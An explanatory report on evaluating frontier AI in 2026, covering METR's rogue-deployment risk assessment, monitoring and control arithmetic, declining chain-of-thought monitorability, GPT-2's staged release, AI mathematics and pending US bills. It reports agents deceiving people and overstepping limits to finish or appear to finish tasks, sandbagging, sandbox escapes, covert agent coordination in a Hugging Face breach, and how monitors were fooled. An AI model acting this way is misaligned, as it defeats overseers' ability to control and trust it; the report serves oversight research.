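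AISI also found that Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A monitor has less to read when a model can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning.

Astra hid its sandbagging because OpenAI told it to, so these results are not evidence that it secretly sandbagged in the biology or self-improvement tests. But they make those two ratings less certain than the cyber rating, because a model can pretend to lack an ability. The cyber rating depends mainly on attacks that worked, and a model can't fake breaking into a browser when experts check the result.

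## Testing companies as well as models

OpenAI's ratings of Astra, like most assessments before release, concerned one model at one moment. Earlier in 2026, METR had instead examined four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked what harm the AI agents working inside them could do. This question concerned internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model before or instead of releasing it, so it also applied to models that the public might never use. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

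### How METR assessed the companies

METR focused on one danger, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about the models' abilities and rate of improvement, and about how staff used and monitored them.

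METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR tested what agents could do with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. To judge whether agents might attempt harm, it collected incidents from system cards, companies' private disclosures and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to hide this. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, which seems wise because models often recognise tests.

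The companies' accounts of how their staff use AI also counted as evidence. METR separately published a survey on the automation of research and software engineering, though it is generally wary of such surveys. When it criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to approve the report. OpenAI did have that right over the Sol evaluation a month later.

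The companies still had considerable influence. Until a company approved its disclosures, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore more useful for judging the industry than for identifying the company with the weakest safeguards.

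### What METR found

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

Agents did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or finding software flaws. They completed some projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

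The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The best evidence of its quality came from a separate collaboration, in which a METR researcher spent three weeks (according to METR's *Updates*) inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled some of the monitors. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would otherwise have caught the attempts almost immediately. Models at the time had to write down long chains of reasoning, which monitors could read, so METR judged that it would be very hard for a model to do the same.

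METR thought its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. The bound covered four companies' agents and safeguards over one month. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

That warning has proved fairly accurate. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack of Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had authorised. People had started those agents as part of a test, so the case fits METR's definition only loosely. METR also gave no probability or date, so its forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

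METR repeated the exercise between August and October 2026. It now proposes that developers work with it to answer three public questions: whether their training may be hiding worse misalignment, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

### Why a check at release can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued for looking inside companies. Testing before release suits cars and toys because they mostly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still in the laboratory. Someone might steal its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might sabotage research or copy its weights elsewhere. Even if the company withdrew the model after release or stopped using it internally, someone could still steal its weights. METR therefore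 wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest.

Events in 2026 strengthened the argument for testing companies as well as models. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved inside Anthropic after passing a 24-hour review, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that models had escaped restricted environments in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

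Outside testers can cause harm this way too. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October, including monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

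Some models never reach a release test because their developers don't intend to release them. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to offer it to the public. Anthropic says it evaluates such models, but outsiders learn only what it chooses to publish.

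Keeping the strongest models in-house could become normal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. According to the sources, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

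The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are. But neither company disputed the main point in its reply to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. If companies do keep their best models to themselves, tests tied to release will cover only the weaker ones, and the public will know less about the models that most worry their developers.

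Release tests are still necessary, as METR says, because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to spread knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction. Release also exposes many more people to any fault in a model, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery, and publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

Release tests also cover the gaps between company reviews. METR's first exercise ended in mid-March and its second began in August. OpenAI published Sol's system card in July, so a schedule with only those two reviews would not have covered Sol before its release.

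### Time, access and money

Both kinds of assessment depend on outsiders having enough time and access. In late July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model before release instead of weeks, as they had before. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that several testers often share one connection to a model that has a usage limit. They soon reach the limit and cannot run large tests, so the model may look weaker than it is.

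Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the problem to companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. METR's account of its own risk report supports his view. METR says it designed the option of a silent exit, and set a high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships.

The companies seem to have less influence over METR through money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies it studies. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, but even a well-funded tester can't buy access to an unreleased model.

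A good test can cost more than smaller testers can afford. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious, unpublished security flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing power by ending tests once an estimate is precise enough, but it doesn't reduce the cost of building the tasks.

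Investigations after an incident face similar limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face breach. They concentrated on one week in July, according to METR's account (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). They did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's internal investigation. U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) has asked OpenAI whether it restricted the information the investigators could see. METR wants investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

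### What control would have to show

A developer's simplest argument for safety is that its model lacks the abilities an attack requires, as miclchen writes in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. That argument is failing for the strongest models, at least in cybersecurity. The main alternative is control, which means using safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and human review that should prevent serious harm even if the developer has misjudged the model's abilities or motives.

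For control to take the place of inability, a developer would need to know how often its agents attempt something seriously harmful, how often monitors catch them, and how often this happens in time. Let $N$ be the number of tasks, $r$ the share in which an agent makes such an attempt, $d$ the share of attempts that monitors detect, and $s$ the share of detected attempts that someone or something stops before the damage is done. If every other attempt succeeds, the number of successes is

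$$N\,r\,(1 - d\,s)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and attempt serious harm in one of every 100,000, or 100 times in total. If monitors detect 90% of these attempts and the company stops 80% of those detected in time, 28 succeed. Raising detection to 99% would reduce that number to 21. Keeping detection at 90% but stopping 99% of detected attempts in time would reduce it to 11.

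The first of these quantities, $r$, is hard to measure because a company sees only the attempts it catches. If monitors flag 90 attempts, the true total is 100 if they catch 90% of attempts, but 180 if they catch 50%. AISI had the same difficulty when it counted cheating, even though it had tested its monitor on examples that people had found by hand.

Testers therefore need to test detection separately, by planting attempts they know about. METR (2026) gave agents a second task alongside their official one, and had another model, the monitor, review their actions and flag any agent pursuing something other than the official task. It measured how detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, and how much it helped to let the monitor read the agent's reasoning. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts, testers would need it to catch about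 300 in a row.

Even 300 detections might be misleading. An agent trying to avoid detection would choose when to act, so the average detection rate could be much higher than the rate in the situations it would choose. Testers therefore have skilled people play the agent and look for the weakest point. In October 2026, METR reported that a three-week test of this kind had found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

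Control doesn't remove the need to measure capability either. A safeguard that withstands a human red team is reassuring only if the model is no better than the team at getting past it, so someone still has to estimate the model's skill at stealth. That is a narrower task than predicting everything a model can do. METR found agents weak at stealth in early 2026, but this may change with each new model.

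A monitor that reviews logs the next morning cannot stop an attack that takes ten minutes. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own models only after the damage was done, and Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. False alarms can also cause delays. If monitors wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 10 million tasks in the example, reviewers would have to sort 90 real alarms from 10,000 false ones.

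### Visible reasoning as evidence

Monitors have so far relied heavily on reading what models write while they reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a unique but possibly fragile opportunity. METR's fairly reassuring view of monitoring in early 2026 also depended on reading models' reasoning.

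UK AISI expected oversight of AI systems to degrade, and its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this could happen. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

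One sign is how much models can work out without writing anything down, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's mathematics tests. Newer models are also better at following instructions to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models had trouble controlling what they wrote even when they knew someone was monitoring them.

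AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because AISI had told the models to escape, these figures are evidence about detection but not about how often a model would try on its own.

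OpenAI expects models' written reasoning to keep becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lowering the loss is a main aim of training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI describes its measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies, but together they suggest that the decline will continue as models improve.

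UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core safeguard, and monitors can use actions and internal activations as well as text. But METR concluded that models would find it very hard to do what its researcher did at Anthropic because they would have to write out their plans. Someone would have to repeat that test for models that can do more of their planning without writing it out.

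## What it would take to weigh effects on society in advance

Developers use monitoring and other controls to stop agents from taking unauthorised actions. These measures do little about the effects of how people choose to use a model, which developers have both overestimated and underestimated. In 2019, OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but later found little sign of it. In 2026, AI companies solved famous mathematical problems partly to show what their models could do, and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, protested that this was harming their discipline.

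### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI used the time between releases to study the risks and benefits of each larger version. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company also hoped to give others time to prepare for misuse and society time to adapt.

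One of its partners, Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible the model's text was:

| Version (parameters) | Released in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | None given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest version. That is a sensible way to judge one release, but a company that only ever compares a model with the one before it could approve any number of small steps. (In 2025, OpenAI reasoned the other way about ChatGPT agent, when it worried that several small improvements might together reach its High level for biology.)

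Other findings were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but did not think it was accurate enough to use alone. False alarms could easily outnumber real cases if machine-written text were rare, as with detectors of sandbagging.

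After nine months, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It conceded that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the model had also become less effective. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers fully or partly reproduced GPT-2 during 2019, and that one announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

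OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but the evidence is weak because the company could not see what people did with downloaded copies. The fear was reasonable for later models. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although they had little systematic data on how common it was.

MIT Technology Review reported at the time that Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence praised the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's Jack Clark answered that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them.

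### Mathematics in 2026

The public could follow AI's progress in mathematics as it happened. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Unsolved problems were also being resolved faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 resolutions in six months among the 100 open problems that papers mention most, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

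None of this had much bearing on whether a company could release a model. Between them, the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model could go from solving no famous mathematical problems to solving dozens without reaching any of these thresholds, unless the mathematics was useful for an attack, as with HAWK. So even a perfect forecast of a model's mathematical ability would have had no obvious role in the decision to release it.

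On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, Tao and 24 other medallists protested in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that famous problems would stop serving as a measure of understanding if companies mass-produced answers. Until now, they said, nobody could solve such a problem without developing new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching.

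The medallists also complained that companies announced solutions too hastily to cite the earlier work behind them, so the people who did that work might not get credit. They added that students learn to do research by working on problems an experienced mathematician has picked for them, and that nobody knows what will replace this when a model can solve the problems first.

Mathematicians had foreseen some of this. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, traces the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) to a workshop in Leiden in September 2025, a year before the medallists' protest. The declaration appeared in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Because it was a call to action, nobody can score it afterwards as they could a forecast. Being close to the companies did little to help people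 foresee the effects. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months before he signed the protest.

People still disagree about how much harm there has been. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who predicts that the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already work with proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and thinks they can study a model's proofs the same way. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Pachter agrees with the medallists about the companies but denies that mathematicians had been looking after students and ideas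 very well themselves.

These replies show that some of the harm may be temporary, or older than AI. They don't show that anyone weighed it beforehand.

### From an ability to its effects

A model's effects on society depend on who gets access to it, how they use it, how other people adapt, and who gains or loses as a result, and capability evaluations don't measure any of these.

OpenAI's next mathematical release, for example, published on 6 October, contained results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, a great many people could soon do the same.

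Proofs had become quick to produce but still took a long time to read. The 372 results took about 1,100 hours of model time. If a specialist needed two weeks to absorb each one, reading them all would take about 16 years of full-time work. The two-week figure is invented for illustration and is probably too low. The proof checker Lean had certified 42% of the results, which reduces the checking but doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Scientific American reported that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

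Credit for ideas is harder to trace. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. A mathematician still looking for a first permanent job might have felt differently.

Three randomised trials from 2026 show how much an AI tutor's effect depends on how it is used. The trials measure effects in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move that student to about the 36th.

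| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, which students seldom used | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to a tutor in some sections of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 |

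The first result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), the second from Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), and the third from Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026).

AI tutors may help learning when a teacher is in charge and harm it when students are left to themselves, but the trials can't establish this because they also differed in country, age, software and what they measured. They do show that "an AI tutor" has no single effect on learning that a developer could discover before release. No one could have predicted from a model's score on a mathematics benchmark whether students would learn more or less.

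The Tennessee result also shows how low use can hide an effect. If a share $a$ of students has access, a share $u$ of those use the tutor, and each user gains $e$, the average gain over all students is

$$a \times u \times e$$

If, for illustration, 80% of students had access to the tutor and 10% of those used it, a gain of 0.26 per user would become an average gain of about 0.02 across all students. An average also doesn't show who benefits. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between students while helping them overall.

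The formula leaves out everyone who doesn't use the tool but has to adapt to it, such as a teacher who redesigns an exam, and in mathematics most of the effects fall on these people.

### Release gradually, wait for evidence, or prepare

People who agree that such effects are hard to predict still disagree about what to do. Some want developers to release a model in stages and learn from each one. Use reveals things that tests miss. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was obvious within two days of its full release, and a smaller release would have exposed fewer people to it. Staged release also lets outsiders audit a model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't have to worry about losing access after an unflattering report, a worry testers still had in 2026.

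But staged release only helps if access stays restricted during each stage and the stages last long enough for someone to learn something. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service. Its weights leaked 12 days later. The same paper notes that serious research on social effects usually takes weeks, months or years. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after Sol's system card, and in Sierra Leone the pupils' use of the tutor alone took eight weeks. At that pace, a developer will often replace a model before anyone knows what effects it had.

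Gradual release might have changed very little for mathematics. The results that upset people came from companies running the models themselves and publishing the output, and limiting customers' access would not have prevented that.

Others want evidence before release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. If a rule requires evidence before release, the developer has to wait for the data, and the public isn't exposed to the model in the meantime. The argument for such a rule is most persuasive when nobody can reverse the outcome, as when a model's weights are published or students leave a field for good.

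Effects on society are hard to weigh in advance because much of the evidence comes only from use. A regulator who had seen only the Sierra Leone trial would probably have approved AI tutors, and one who had seen only the university trial would probably have refused. Either decision would have been wrong for some students. Waiting would also have done harm, because the pupils in Sierra Leone would have gone without the tutors' help.

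Such a rule also requires an evaluator that can finish its tests on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI on these grounds. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have been effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools.

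The third position is to spend less effort on predicting effects and more on helping society withstand them. This works even when the forecast is wrong or a developer won't cooperate. Outsiders copied GPT-2 within months, and by July 2026 open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If withholding a model mostly delays access to its capabilities, the benefit depends on how people use the delay. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example, since it gave defenders a chance to repair software first.

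Preparation still requires some idea of what is coming. It also puts the burden on people who had no say in the matter, such as journal editors. And a defence can help the people it is meant to stop. OpenAI recognised this when it published its GPT-2 detector, which would help researchers but also people trying to evade detection.

How soon a harm becomes visible and whether anyone can undo it seem to matter more than any general preference among these positions. Gradual release suits a harm like flattery, which showed up quickly and which OpenAI could reverse in about a day, but it is a poor way to learn whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The effects on mathematics are slow and spread over many people, and there is no agreed measure of what is being lost, so demanding proof of safety beforehand would have amounted to a ban or a formality. Preparing for those effects was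 more realistic, and companies could have helped by announcing results at a pace that mathematicians could absorb.

### What an assessment would need

A useful assessment would begin with forecasts specific enough to be wrong. In mathematics, a forecaster could predict how many AI-written proofs the leading journals will receive next year, how long referees will take over them, and how many students will start doctorates. Someone independent should hold the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes. A common way to do this for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

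$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that then happened scores 0.81 on it, and one who gave 70% scores 0.09. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that would have done better to admit ignorance.

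OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that a developer can record predictions of a model's behaviour in advance. On the whole, those forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change, which shows why forecasts should be compared with that assumption. Developers can't simply rely on specialists either, since virologists greatly overestimated how well novices using models would do in the laboratory trial. Mathematicians may have been better judges of their own field, but we can't tell without recorded forecasts.

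Forecasts about use need trials with real users behind them, and such trials have to be large if the average effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For the Sierra Leone effect of 0.26, that is about 232. For an average effect of 0.02, as in the example where few students used the tutor, it is about 39,000.

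Students in the same class also tend to do similarly well, so each one adds less information than an independent person would. If classes have 30 students and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes (a plausible but invented figure), the trial needs 3.9 times as many people. That raises the number in each group from 232 to about 905, or about 30 classes. A school system could feasibly run such a trial, but it would be slow compared with how often companies now release models.

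A trial can also mislead when a tool affects people who don't have it. Suppose a tutor helps some applicants win places at a selective school, and applicants without it lose those places. Comparing the two groups would make the tutor's benefit to its users look twice as large as it was, and would hide that the total number of places had not changed. Randomising whole towns rather than individuals would help. Mathematics has no second research community to use as a control group, so forecasters there would have to rely on trends before and after a release, and on differences between fields that AI reached earlier and later.

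Benefits need as much scrutiny as harms, especially because the companies that estimate them have something to sell. The benefit of the October results is hard to estimate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful if mathematicians understood them. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who don't understand the results can't work out what they need to ask. If Cohn is right, counting solved problems greatly overstates the benefit until someone explains the solutions. Aaronson half suggests that AI models might also understand and apply the results, which would preserve the practical benefit but not the one the medallists care about.

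Adding benefits and harms together also loses information. A release might save millions of people an hour a week and end the careers of a few thousand. Whether that is worthwhile is partly a moral question that no evaluation can settle, but assessors can at least report the effects on each group separately.

Finally, staged access needs rules for when to stop. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the largest one. But the company didn't say how much misuse would change the plan, and it kept the decision for itself. A proper rule would set, before anyone saw the results, what to measure, what limit to apply and who could stop the release. OpenAI had set none of these for flattery by its models in April 2025.

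The number of users in each stage limits how rare a harm it can reveal. If 10,000 people use a model and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in 2025, that would be 150,000 people. To be fairly sure that fewer than 1,000 of them would be seriously harmed, a developer would need about 1.5 million early users with no such cases, and would have to be confident of noticing any case. The early users would also have to resemble the later ones, which volunteers and security professionals generally don't.

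A release stage with a few thousand users is good for finding common faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones. Stopping a release also can't recall what has already spread, such as a set of weights or a published proof.

### What pending US bills would ask for

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would produce the evidence.

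| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must show | That the model meets government safety standards | Enough to gain approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |

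The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline in November through Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the draft that followed, evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, including models that companies use only internally. CAISI could also require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Enforcing those bounds would require a reliable measure of how fast capabilities are growing, which neither METR's time horizons nor Anthropic's trend test provided for the strongest models of 2026.

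A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. The office of Representative Whitesides says evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work goes through without human review. These figures would be more useful than another staff survey if companies counted the same things in the same way.

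The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closest to asking for a weighing of good against harm. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office sets out a benchmark for independent assessors, under which safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July wording shows how demanding such a test would be.

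Suppose that a model's expected benefits are worth \$500 million, and that the catastrophe in question would cost \$100 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below

$$\frac{0.5}{100} = 0.5\%$$

An assessor who put the chance at 0.3% would accept the model, and one who put it at 1% would reject it. Such events are too rare for anyone to find out in practice which assessor was better calibrated. Developers still can't say with confidence whether their models give novices significant help with known biological weapons, which is only one of the things an assessor would have to know. The summary doesn't explain how to estimate the benefits either.

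The benchmark also counts only one kind of harm. The July bill (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than \$1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious unsupervised misconduct by the model, or its escape from control. The mental health crises that the *New York Times* found among ChatGPT users would not qualify, because they happened one at a time. Lower grades and the loss of credit in mathematics would not qualify either. Under the July wording, an assessor could count improvements in education as a benefit of a model but could not count a decline in education as a harm.

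The narrow definition excludes slower effects on society, and none of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, gives anyone the job of forecasting those effects. The definition is still defensible, because a regulator with the power to stop a release should probably use that power only for extreme harms, and a law that covered every social effect would invite a great deal of litigation.

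Liability might fill a small part of the gap. The SAFE AI Act would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to predict such actions. The act wouldn't help the mathematicians, because OpenAI intended to publish those proofs.

Some requirements may take effect sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. By comparison, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.
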